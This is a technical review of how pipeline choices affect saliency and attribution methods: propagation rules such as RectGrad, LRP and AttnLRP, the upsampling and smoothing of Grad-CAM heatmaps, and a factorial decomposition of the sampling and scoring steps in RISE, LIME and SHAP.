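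RectGrad also multiplies the final signal by the input and discards negative results. It can optionally suppress signals at the image border and spread the signal more smoothly through pooling layers. The multiplication matters for the headline results. In one retraining test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, Kim and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The plain gradient scored 0.5568 and RectGrad scored 0.5385. Multiplying the plain gradient by the input, with no new propagation rule, gave a score of 0.5408, which achieves 87% of RectGrad's improvement over the plain gradient.

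When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead, the area above the curve (lower is better) fell from 0.4455 for the gradient to 0.3382 for RectGrad. Multiplying by the input accounts for only about a quarter of that drop, so the rest of the pipeline seems to help here. Comparing RectGrad with guided backpropagation times the input, which is RectGrad at $\tau = 0$, would isolate the effect of the percentile, but the results include guided backpropagation only without the multiplication.

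The multiplication also does some harm, because a pixel with value zero gets no credit however much the network relied on it. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) shows that RectGrad fails to highlight dark areas even when they are relevant to the class, and that omitting the multiplication removes this bias. A user who saw only the finished maps could easily attribute the bias to the propagation rule.

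### Removing the preference for positive signals

*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) tests the preference for positive signals by comparing three methods that have it with counterparts that lack only this preference. The counterpart of guided backpropagation is the plain gradient. The RectGrad counterpart compares the absolute value of the contribution with the threshold, and the LRP counterpart sets $\gamma$ to 0 instead of infinity.

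The first test resets the weights of VGG-16 to random values, layer by layer from the output to the input. A faithful map should change, because the network no longer computes the same thing. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the maps from all three methods that favour positive signals stayed similar to the originals, while the maps from their counterparts changed.

Another test measures the rank correlation between edge patterns in the maps for an image's most and least likely classes. A value near 1 means the map barely depends on the class. Khakzar and colleagues also ran the pointing game on images with several kinds of object. In a restricted version, they used only the map for the top class to locate every object. If accuracy stays the same, the maps for the different classes must point to the same place.

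| Method | Similarity across classes | Pointing game (%) | Restricted version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| RectGrad with absolute contributions | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| LRP, γ = ∞ | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| LRP, γ = 0 | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |

In every pair, removing the preference for positive signals makes the maps depend more on the class. Since this happens in three otherwise different methods, it is good evidence that the preference causes the insensitivity to class. But Khakzar and colleagues observe that even without the preference, the maps for many images still look much alike across classes.

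The table also supplies the combination of rule and percentile missing from the original RectGrad study. With a threshold of zero, RectGrad becomes guided backpropagation, and the version with absolute contributions becomes the plain gradient. Four of the rows therefore form a two-by-two factorial design. Here are their scores in the ordinary pointing game:

| | No threshold | Threshold on contributions |
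|---|---|---|
| Both signs pass | 52.7 | 59.5 |
| Only positive contributions pass | 48.7 | 51.2 |

The threshold has a main effect of +4.65 points and blocking negative contributions has a main effect of −6.15, so RectGrad scores 1.5 points below the plain gradient. Anyone who compared only those two methods would conclude that RectGrad's changes achieve little, because the gain and the larger loss mostly cancel. The best of the four cells is nearly the same as the version that Kim and colleagues rejected after looking at sample images.

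The interaction is −4.3 points, so the threshold helps more when both signs can pass. These estimates have no error bars, and Khakzar and colleagues don't state the percentile. If they kept the same numerical threshold in both versions of RectGrad, the absolute version let more units through, which could explain part of its advantage.

### The gamma sweep

The pairs compare only the two extremes of $\gamma$ in the γ-rule. Rao and colleagues tried $\gamma$ values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and infinity on VGG19 and ResNet152, using their grids of four photographs. They varied $\gamma$ in the convolutional layers after the first, which had its own rule, and kept the ε-rule in the fully connected layers. LRP localised poorly at values up to 0.01, particularly at the input, but localised well at every depth at the higher values.

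Rao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. If the convolutional layers pass back only positive contributions, relevance keeps its sign from the final layer to the input. The ε-rule already localises well at the final layer, so the input map does too. Their score also counts only positive attribution. If this explanation is right, LRP's good result at the input comes largely from the last layers, and the map omits the negative contributions in between. They consider this likely but report no experiment that changes the final layer's relevance while keeping $\gamma$ fixed.

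The sweep seems to contradict Khakzar and colleagues, who found that $\gamma = \infty$ gives nearly the same map for every class. The most likely reason is that the sweep uses the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, which lets evidence for and against a class enter with opposite signs before the positive-only rule applies. Khakzar and colleagues describe no such exception. If they applied $\gamma = \infty$ from the output down, negative relevance could never arise. Their similarity measure also compares edges, so it may miss a change of sign.

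Contrastive excitation backpropagation makes the first explanation more credible. Excitation backpropagation is another name for the z-plus rule. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the contrastive version, which also computes a map for an artificial output with all the class's weights negated and subtracts it from the class's own map. This restores information about the class even though both maps use only positive connections. A direct test would pair each rule for the fully connected layers with each value of $\gamma$ and score every combination on both measures.

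### Equal networks with different maps

Applying LRP to ResNet152 also requires choosing how to handle its batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel. Rao and colleagues merged them into the neighbouring convolutional or fully connected layers before applying LRP. Replacing them with separate 1×1 convolutions would leave the network's outputs unchanged but could alter the maps. The sweep holds this choice fixed, so it does not measure the effect.

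The maps can differ because LRP uses the values inside the network, while the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. If we add two units to the worked layer that both respond to the same irrelevant patch of the image, each with activation 5, and give them output weights of 100 and −100, their contributions cancel and the output is still 1. The gradients through the two units also cancel when they reach the patch, but the z-plus rule ignores the unit with the negative weight and gives the other 500/507 of the relevance, almost 99%.

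Rao and colleagues built the same kind of cancellation into VGG19 in their DiFull test. They added a linear layer with two units that summed the features of the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign. The network computed the same function as before, yet LRP moved almost all the attribution to those photographs, which could not affect the output. This shows that a high DiFull score for LRP depends on how the network's function is implemented. The test did not measure how often ordinary training produces such cancellations.

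### Rules for transformers

The same problems arise in transformers. An attention layer computes weights with a softmax and uses them to average value vectors. Its output is a product of weights and values, so a propagation rule has to divide the relevance between them. AttnLRP gives half to each and propagates the weights' half back through the softmax. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values.

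The equal split again makes the result depend on how the network is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$. Setting any one of them to zero lowers the output by 24, so by that standard they matter equally.

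You and colleagues then compared both variants' word scores in BERT, a language model, with the effect of removing each word in turn. On SST, a collection of film-review sentences, the mean correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On IMDB's longer reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26, respectively. The team also switched the treatment of attention one layer at a time, and cumulatively from either end of the network. Switching the middle and later layers produced the largest gains.

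They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But CP-LRP both drops the softmax rule and gives the values all the relevance instead of half. Keeping the equal split and discarding the half that goes to the weights would separate the two changes. CP-LRP's advantage also depends on the metric. On SST, AttnLRP scores slightly higher (0.83 against 0.79, higher being better) in a test that removes words in order of relevance.

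*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives AttnLRP as the gradient times the input, with changes only to product, normalisation and activation layers. The softmax rule is the ordinary gradient times the input. Further ablations should be easy to run, because each of the three changes could be switched on or off separately.

*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) unifies many of these rules by treating the backward pass as a game in which two players, one for each sign, choose a path from the output to the input. A unit's attribution depends on how much weight the paths through it carry. The plain gradient and the αβ-rule follow from particular versions of the game. A new temperature parameter controls how strongly the paths concentrate on the largest contributions. At a temperature of 1, the result is exactly the αβ-rule for ReLU networks,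 and lower values act as a gradual form of unit selection.

The study's protocol addresses several weaknesses of earlier comparisons. It searched 2,021 configurations on 50 validation images, covering every method with adjustable settings, so that a well-tuned new method could not beat baselines left at poor settings. For each method it chose one configuration for localisation and another for faithfulness, so that a method would not look unfaithful merely because its settings were chosen for localisation. It evaluated both configurations on 565 test images that were not used to choose settings.

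On a vision transformer, the new method placed 71.1% of its attribution on the object (95% confidence interval 69.2 to 73.0). The best baselines, AttnLRP and LRP-γ, reached 64.4% (62.8 to 66.0). On a faithfulness test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first, where lower scores are better, AttnLRP scored 6.43 and the new method 7.48. Choosing the new method's settings for faithfulness improved its score to 6.78, so about two thirds of the gap came from the choice of settings. The intervals account for the sampling of test images but not for the uncertainty from choosing a configuration on only 50 images.

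Equal tuning still doesn't identify which component produced the gain. The winning configuration changes the temperature, the constant $\varepsilon$ and the treatment of attention weights that are sensitive to noise. A separate sweep shows that the temperature matters most. With the other settings near their selected values, localisation fell from 72.3% at a temperature of 0.3 to 46.1% at 1, below the 50.9% of the original αβ-rule. In another ablation, replacing the special attention rule with the full gradient lowered localisation from 71.1% to 62.4%. Like the BERT result, this favours a path through the values alone, but here too the replacement changed more than the softmax.

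## Upsampling and smoothing of heatmaps

A map from a late layer is too small to lay over the image, whatever propagation rule the pipeline uses. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 7 by 7 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in a Grad-CAM heatmap, as Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *CAMERAS* (2021). Interpolation also smooths the map. If smoothness alone raises scores, part of Grad-CAM's lead over input gradients comes from smoothing, which could be applied to any method's maps.

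### What interpolation does to a small grid

Suppose a row of three cells has scores 0, 8 and 0, and each cell is enlarged to four pixels. Nearest-neighbour upsampling copies each score four times. Bilinear interpolation gives each pixel an average of the scores at the closest cell centres, with more weight on the nearer one.

| | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
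| Bilinear | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 5, 7, 7, 5 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |

Both rows add up to 32, but bilinear interpolation has moved 8 of those units into cells that scored zero. On a two-dimensional grid, it also spreads values along the columns, so an isolated cell keeps (3/4)², or 56%, of its total.

Bilinear upsampling gives the same result as nearest-neighbour upsampling followed by a blur that averages over a window one cell wide. For a 7 by 7 map on a 224-pixel image, that window is 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM's usual upsampling therefore includes a substantial blur, while input gradients normally get none.

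### Blurring maps from the input

Rao and colleagues applied a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, to finished input-level maps from integrated gradients and input-times-gradient. The filter's standard deviation was a quarter of the kernel size. On VGG19, localisation on the four-photograph grids improved as the kernel grew. With a kernel of 257 pixels, integrated gradients at the input localised better than Grad-CAM at the final layer.

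Blurring also made the methods succeed and fail on the same images. The table gives the rank correlation between each blurred method's localisation scores and those of final-layer Grad-CAM:

| Kernel width in pixels | Integrated gradients, VGG19 | Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | Input-times-gradient, VGG19 | Input-times-gradient, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
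| 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 17 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 33 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 65 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Bilinear interpolation alone probably doesn't explain why Grad-CAM wins. On these grids, each cell of VGG19's final layer covers 16 pixels, and interpolating between cells blurs the map about as much as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 6.5 pixels. The 257-pixel kernel has a standard deviation of 64, roughly ten times as much. Grad-CAM's blur falls roughly between those of the 17-pixel and 33-pixel kernels, where the correlation is already 0.47 to 0.63 but well below its peak. The rest of the resemblance probably comes from the network, since each unit in the final layer combines information from a wide patch of the image.

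The Gaussian filter also blurs a signed map, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. This cannot happen in Grad-CAM's interpolation, because Grad-CAM discards negative totals before the enlargement. Suppose four pixels in the correct photograph score +5, −3, +5 and −3, and four in a wrong one score +4, −4, +4 and −4. The localisation score counts only positive values, so the correct photograph gets 10 out of 18, or 56%. Averaging each group of four gives +1 everywhere in the correct photograph and 0 everywhere in the wrong one, which raises the score to 100%.

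Rao and colleagues explain the improvement in much the same way. In a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, the input-times-gradient scores of all pixels add up to the output, apart from the bias terms (constants that the layers add). If each part of the output depends on only a small patch, summing the scores over a patch of that size gives the patch's net contribution. A Gaussian filter computes a weighted version of this sum.

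The bias terms affect whether smoothing helps. Smoothing input-times-gradient helped on VGG19 but not on ResNet18, and Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which the ResNets have and VGG19 lacks. It centres each channel's values around zero, which makes their signs close to arbitrary and leaves the information about whether a contribution is positive or negative in the biases. They tested this on a VGG19 with batch normalisation and found no systematic improvement from larger kernels. This fits the prediction well, although the two VGG19s also have separately trained weights, a small additional difference.

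The effect of smoothing thus depends on both the network and the attribution method. On ResNet18, smoothing still helped integrated gradients, perhaps because that method's scores add up to the change in output from the baseline whether or not the network has biases. An effect averaged over methods and networks would describe none of these cases well.

The blur lowers performance on DiFull, the test with disconnected photographs, because it spreads attribution across the borders between them. Rao and colleagues report only a slight drop.

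### Whether the fine detail is noise

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, filtered the gradient itself. They removed its high frequencies, meaning the components that change rapidly from pixel to pixel, before the attribution method used it. For each combination of method and network, they chose the cut-off that maximised insertion minus deletion on 1,280 images, and then measured the result on 1,280 others. These are the scores on ResNet50:

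| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | not tested |
| RISE | 0.41 | not tested |

Filtering closes about three quarters of the gap between the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, and all of the gap between integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The comparison somewhat favours the filtered methods, because they had a setting tuned for this score and Grad-CAM did not. Filtering made almost no difference on another faithfulness measure, which correlates attribution with the effect of removing random sets of pixels. Muzellec and colleagues discount that measure because it scores even random maps higher when they contain more high frequencies.

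They argue that the fine detail is an artefact. Max-pooling sends the whole gradient to one position in each window, which creates a checkerboard pattern. The pattern also appeared in an untrained network and weakened when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling. The filtered gradient predicted how small changes to the image would affect the output about as accurately as the original gradient did.

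Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that the checkerboard pattern in heatmaps is not all noise. They removed it at its source, which in their networks was convolutions that skip every other position. One method averages the gradient over four small shifts during the backward pass, without changing the network's predictions. For maps from hidden layers, this improved insertion by 0.84% but worsened deletion by 16.2%. Replacing the convolutions with smoother trained substitutes improved insertion by 2.14% and worsened deletion by 11.8%. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on some pixels more than on their neighbours. If so, an accurate map should show a checkerboard.

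SmoothGrad, which appears in the table above, averages the maps from several copies of the image with random noise added, rather than averaging neighbouring pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by retraining ResNet-50 on images without the pixels that each method ranked highest. Averaging the maps from 15 noisy copies worked worse than using a single map. Squaring each map before averaging worked far better than either. The original SmoothGrad paper never described this variant, but its published code used it by default.

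The benchmark by Hooker and colleagues suggests that SmoothGrad-squared depends on an interaction between smoothing and squaring, though its name implies that smoothing matters most. Averaging alone did harm, and squaring alone was apparently not enough. They also tested squared single maps, and report that only SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps, beat a random ranking of the pixels.

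The scores of Muzellec and colleagues allow a similar reading of squaring and filtering. Filtering raises SmoothGrad's score from 0.23 to 0.37, squaring raises it to 0.36, and the two together also give 0.36. Each appears to be a large improvement on its own but adds nothing to the other. The filter's cut-off differs with and without squaring, so the filtering is not exactly the same in both cases, but an interaction of −0.14 is large compared with the other differences in the table.

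### Redistribution instead of interpolation

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Upsampling should Redistribute, Not Interpolate*, object to interpolation for a different reason. They regard a cell's score as a quantity of attribution that upsampling should divide among the cell's pixels, and bilinear interpolation lets some of it leak out. They require four properties:

- The pixels in a cell must add up to the cell's original total.
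- Within a cell, a pixel in a more important segment of the image must get at least as much as a pixel in a less important one.
- A given difference in importance must change the ratio between two pixels by the same factor, whether both are important or both unimportant.
- A pixel's value may depend only on its own cell's total and the segments in that cell.

If the division must also scale in proportion to the total, only one family of formulas satisfies all four. For pixel $x$ in cell $k$, with total $M_k$ and segment importance $s(x)$ between 0 and 1,

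$$\tilde A(x) = M_k\,\frac{e^{s(x)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_{y \in k} e^{s(y)/\varepsilon}}$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ concentrates the attribution more strongly. In the example above, the middle cell has a total of 32. Suppose its left two pixels belong to a segment with importance 0.6 and its right two to one with 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the four pixels get 11.7, 11.7, 4.3 and 4.3, and the neighbouring cells stay at zero.

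The USU algorithm first divides the image into coarse segments. It masks segments, reruns the model and scores each segment by the effect on the prediction. Where the scores change sharply between neighbouring pixels, it splits the segments further, scores the parts, and blends the coarse and fine scores. It repeats this until another round hardly changes the scores or it reaches a maximum depth. Finally, it applies the formula in every cell.

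A variant, IWMR, lacks the first property. It sums the coarse map and redistributes the total over all cells according to segment importance. By the published formula, the coarse map affects the result only through its sum, so two Grad-CAM maps that highlight opposite corners of the image would give the same result if their sums were equal.

Buono and colleagues first tested USU on artificial images of circles, triangles and squares, with a network trained to ignore the background. USU raised overlap with the true shape from 0.79 with bilinear interpolation to 0.86, and the pointing game score from 78% to 100%. They then tested it on three networks, using 1,000 images from each of three photograph collections. They measured infidelity, the squared error when the map is used to predict the effect of altering the image. On ImageNet with VGG16, USU reduced Grad-CAM's infidelity from 6.9 million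 to just over 0.1 million.

They attribute the improvement largely to conserving each cell's total. Their own results make this unlikely, because nearest-neighbour upsampling conserves the totals too. It is what the formula gives when $\varepsilon$ is very large and the segment scores stop mattering. Together with bilinear interpolation and IWMR, it completes a two-by-two design. The scores below are for Grad-CAM on ImageNet with VGG16, in a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first (lower is better):

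| | Segment scores ignored | Segment scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Cell totals conserved | Nearest neighbour: 0.62 | USU: 0.27 |
| Cell totals not conserved | Bilinear: 0.60 | IWMR: 0.29 |

Using the segment scores lowers the result by 0.33 on average, and conserving the totals has an average effect of zero. Infidelity follows the same pattern, with 7.2 million for nearest neighbour and between 0.11 and 0.13 million for both new variants. (The paper's tables disagree about which variant is lower on ImageNet.)

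The segment scores come from masking parts of the image and observing the prediction, so they are themselves an attribution method. Although USU is presented as an upsampling method, it therefore adds a second explanation to Grad-CAM. IWMR uses none of Grad-CAM's spatial pattern and scores nearly as well as USU, so most of the gain seems to come from the masking. Masking is also close to what the pixel-removal test measures.

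Buono and colleagues partly crossed attribution methods with upsamplers. They combined seven methods with bilinear interpolation, USU and IWMR, but all seven were close relatives of Grad-CAM or other methods that merge maps from inner layers, and they reported only infidelity. On ImageNet, USU reduced infidelity by a factor of 371 to 466 for every method, which they take as evidence that the gain does not depend on the attribution method.

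For a given image, all seven IWMR maps should have the same pattern and differ only by a constant factor. Yet their average infidelity ranges from 0.63 to 4.88, and it ranks the seven methods in the same order as it does after bilinear interpolation. Infidelity here appears to depend on the overall scale of a map's values, so it cannot show whether a better upsampler would change which attribution method locates the evidence best. Repeating the comparison with a score that depends only on the ranking of pixels would show this.

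### When a new method also raises the resolution

CAMERAS, Jalwana and colleagues' method, differs from Grad-CAM in both resolution and attribution. It enlarges the image in steps up to about 1,000 pixels a side and runs the network on each version. It then resizes the last convolutional layer's activations and gradients to the original image size by bilinear interpolation, averages each over the versions, and multiplies the two averages position by position. Grad-CAM uses one image size and averages the gradient over positions.

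In the pointing game on VOC07 with ResNet50, CAMERAS scored 94.2% against Grad-CAM's 90.4%, and 88.8% against 82.3% on difficult images. On COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes, it scored 69.9% against 57.3%. The two methods were much closer on VGG16, where CAMERAS scored 86.2% against Grad-CAM's 86.6% on VOC07, and 55.4% against 54.2% on COCO.

Jalwana and colleagues attribute their results to combining detailed gradients with averaging over image sizes. Their main text includes no ablation that separates the two. It reports only that performance improves as the maximum image size increases, up to about 1,000 pixels, and that varying the number of steps between five and ten makes little difference.

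The missing comparison can be partly inferred. The gradient at a ResNet's last convolutional layer is the same at every position, so it has no spatial detail to preserve. Nearly all of the gain on ResNet50 must therefore come from using several image sizes, and CAMERAS on this network is essentially Grad-CAM averaged over enlarged copies of the image. On VGG16, where the gradients vary by position, CAMERAS hardly improves on Grad-CAM.

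Higher resolution may not be the only reason for the improvement. Enlarging the image gives the last layer more cells, but it also makes objects appear larger to the network, and averaging over several runs may cancel errors. Running Grad-CAM once at the largest size would separate the first two effects from the averaging.

RefineCAM, a more recent method from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem. It enlarges maps from several layers by bilinear interpolation and multiplies them together, but the ablation varies only how the maps are combined, not how they are enlarged. Multiplication beat the geometric mean for four of five methods, for example by 0.74 to 0.70. Because the geometric mean is a root of the product, both maps rank the pixels identically, so the difference can come only from the map's contrast, to which the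 paper's score is sensitive by design. Domeniconi and colleagues instead suggest that multiplication filters noise better.

### Smoothing as a legitimate part of a method

There is a good case for smoothing. A single pixel is rarely meaningful for classification or to a person, so it may be better to report the net contribution of a region. Rao and colleagues' explanation supports this for networks without batch normalisation, where the blurred map approximates a sum with a clear meaning. Muzellec and colleagues make a similar case for the gradient. On this view, Grad-CAM should not be penalised for being smooth.

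However, that argument justifies smoothing for every method, so it does not justify comparing a smoothed map with an unsmoothed one and attributing the difference to Grad-CAM's channel weights. A fair test would tune the blur for each method on separate images, with no blur as an option, and report scores with and without it. Existing results suggest that much of Grad-CAM's advantage over integrated gradients would disappear in such a test. For input-times-gradient, the effect of blurring would depend on the network, so a paper that tested only VGG19 could easily report a gain from blurring that most modern convolutional networks would not show.

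## A factorial study of RISE, LIME and SHAP

Methods that alter the image and rerun the model, such as RISE, LIME and SHAP, have no layer or propagation rule to choose, but their pipelines contain just as many replaceable parts, including a smoothing step much like Grad-CAM's. Benchmarks usually compare RISE, LIME and SHAP as whole methods. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) instead tested over 300 combinations of their parts.

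### From altered images to a heatmap

The methods share six steps:

1. Divide the image into segments (grid cells for RISE, superpixels for LIME).
2. Sample sets of segments to hide.
3. For each set, make a copy of the image with those segments covered or faded out.
4. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the class.
5. Compute a score for each segment from the recorded probabilities.
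6. Spread the segment scores over the pixels.

Most of the attention usually goes to step 5, the scoring rule. For a segment $s$, let $K_s$ be the mean probability over the copies that keep $s$ visible, $H_s$ the mean over the copies that hide it, and $Y$ the probability for the original image. Let $X$ be the set of visible segments in a copy, $y_X$ the model's output for that copy, and $n$ the number of segments. Four of the rules are then:

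$$\begin{aligned}
\text{RISE:}\quad & w_s = K_s\\
\text{PDA:}\quad & w_s = Y - H_s\\
\text{LIME:}\quad & \min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_X \Big(y_X - b - \sum_{s \in X} w_s\Big)^2\\
\text{SHAP:}\quad & \min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_X \pi(X)\Big(y_X - b - \sum_{s \in X} w_s\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(X) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|X|}\,|X|\,(n-|X|)}
\end{aligned}$$

PDA stands for prediction difference analysis, an older method. LIME and SHAP both fit a linear model and use its coefficients as scores. The LIME rule here is simplified. The original version by Ribeiro and colleagues also gives more weight to copies close to the original image, and first picks a few segments with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.

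Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived SHAP's weights $\pi$ from game theory. With these weights, the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the regression includes every possible copy. A segment's Shapley value is the change in output when that segment becomes visible, averaged over all the orders in which the segments could appear. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy three conditions they considered desirable, one of which is that the scores and the output for a fully hidden image add up to the output for the original. The weights are very large for copies with almost everything or almost nothing hidden, and small in between. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a 2016 paper on the same weights, reported that, as a scoring rule, they divide non-linear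 effects among features quite differently from LIME's weights.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has three segments. The model gives "dog" 40% with only the head visible, 20% with only the body, 80% with both and 0% with neither, and the grass makes no difference. With all eight copies, the scores are:

| Scoring rule | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| PDA | 70 | 60 | 45 |
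| LIME | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| SHAP | 50 | 30 | 0 |

RISE gives the grass 35 because many of the copies that show the grass also show parts of the dog. But all four rules rank the segments in the same order here, and three of them always agree when every combination occurs once. Half the copies then show $s$ and half hide it, so $K_s + H_s = 2m$, where $m$ is the overall mean. The PDA score is therefore $K_s + Y - 2m$, and the LIME coefficient is $2K_s - 2m$. Both increase with $K_s$, so RISE, PDA and LIME must rank the segments identically. SHAP can rank them differently, but only with four or more segments.

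For step 6, LIME copies each segment's score to all its pixels, while RISE produces a smooth map. Pihlgren and Främling adapted RISE's approach to the other rules. If $M_s^p$ is the strength with which the mask for segment $s$ fades pixel $p$, the pixel's score is

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s M_s^p\, w_s}{\sum_s M_s^p}$$

On a grid with bilinear masks, this amounts to bilinear interpolation of the 49 segment scores, the same operation that enlarges a Grad-CAM map.

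### The experiment and its score

Pihlgren and Främling explained the top prediction of three classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They varied these components:

- **Segmentation and smoothing:** a 7 by 7 grid with bilinear or Gaussian smoothing, or about 49 SLIC superpixels with Gaussian smoothing.
- **Sampling:** hiding one segment at a time, showing one at a time, hiding each segment at random with probability one half, or "entropic" sampling. The entropic order starts with nothing hidden and everything hidden, continues with one segment hidden and one visible, then two, and so on.
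- **Number of copies:** for random and entropic sampling, 50, 400, or a largest size of 4,000 (8,000 for ResNet-50).
- **Scoring rule:** the four above and CIU (contextual importance and utility), which uses the largest and smallest outputs instead of averages.
- **Spreading:** one score per segment or one per pixel.

The whole experiment took close to a billion runs of the classifiers.

They scored each map by symmetric relevance gain (SRG), a measure from Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. It combines the usual deletion test, which covers the most influential pixels first, with its reverse, which covers the least influential first and should leave the class probability high for a long time. SRG is the difference between the average probabilities:

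$$\mathrm{SRG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} p_k^{\text{least first}} - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} p_k^{\text{most first}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the original top class at step $k$, from the intact image at $k=1$ to a fully covered one at $k=10$. Higher scores are better, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Blücher and colleagues designed the measure to be less sensitive to the colour used to cover the pixels than either test alone.

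SRG uses only the ranking of the pixels, so it would not reflect the fact that RISE gives the grass 35 and SHAP gives it 0. Yet Lundberg and Lee's conditions concern this kind of difference.

### Sampling against scoring

RISE samples at random. Pihlgren and Främling treat entropic sampling as SHAP's default. At the largest sample size, the RISE combination of sampling and scoring has an SRG of 25.6% and the SHAP combination has 18.8%. Anyone who compared only these two might credit RISE's scoring rule with a gain of 6.8 points. The experiment also includes the two crossed combinations:

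| | RISE scoring | SHAP scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 25.6 | 24.0 |
| Entropic sampling | 17.8 | 18.8 |

Random sampling scores 7.8 points higher than entropic sampling with RISE scoring and 5.2 points higher with SHAP scoring, a main effect of 6.5. RISE scoring is 1.6 points better than SHAP scoring with random sampling but 1.0 point worse with entropic sampling, so its main effect is 0.3. The interaction is 2.6 points, much larger than the main effect of the scoring rule, so which rule is better depends on the sampling.

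The credit for each component also depends on which one changes first. Starting from the SHAP combination, there are two ways to reach the RISE combination:

| Order of changes | Credit to sampling | Credit to scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling first (18.8 → 24.0 → 25.6) | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Scoring rule first (18.8 → 17.8 → 25.6) | 7.8 | −1.0 |
| Average of both orders | 6.5 | 0.3 |

The new scoring rule supplies almost a quarter of the gain if the two changes are made in one order, but in the other order it makes the result worse, and the change in sampling more than makes up for the loss. Both accounts are arithmetically correct. Averaging over the two orders gives the main effect of each change, which is also its Shapley value. SHAP does the same calculation for segments of an image.

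Ordinary ablations, which replace one component at a time, would not separate the effects of the sampling and the scoring rule. Replacing the sampling in the RISE combination lowers the result by 7.8 points, and replacing the scoring rule lowers it by 1.6. These losses add up to 9.4 points, but the whole gap is 6.8. The excess is the interaction between the two components, which both ablations include.

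### Why entropic sampling does badly

With 49 segments, there are 2,452 ways to hide or show at most two of them and another 36,848 ways to hide or show exactly three. Even with 8,000 copies in entropic order, every copy therefore has at most three segments hidden or at most three shown, so the model receives only images that are nearly intact or nearly blank.

This may not be a fair picture of SHAP. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) describes the standard algorithm as drawing copies at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights $\pi$. With 49 segments, about 57% of such copies would have between 4 and 45 segments hidden, a range that includes none of the entropic copies. The 6.5 points therefore measure the loss from this fixed order, and standard SHAP sampling might lose much less.

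Sampling and scoring are also not fully separate in SHAP. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing copies in proportion to $\pi$ and fitting an unweighted regression has the same target as drawing them uniformly and weighting the regression by $\pi$. So SHAP scoring with random sampling, one of the crossed combinations, is a legitimate version of SHAP, though probably an inefficient one, because random sampling rarely produces the unbalanced copies that SHAP weights most. A copy with 18 visible segments gets about six times the weight of one with 24, so a minority of the copies has a large influence on the result.

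### Fewer copies reverse the result

The same calculation at all three sample sizes gives quite different answers:

| Copies per image | RISE combination minus SHAP combination | Main effect of random sampling | Main effect of RISE scoring | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | −1.9 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 | 5.6 | 6.45 | −0.85 | 2.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

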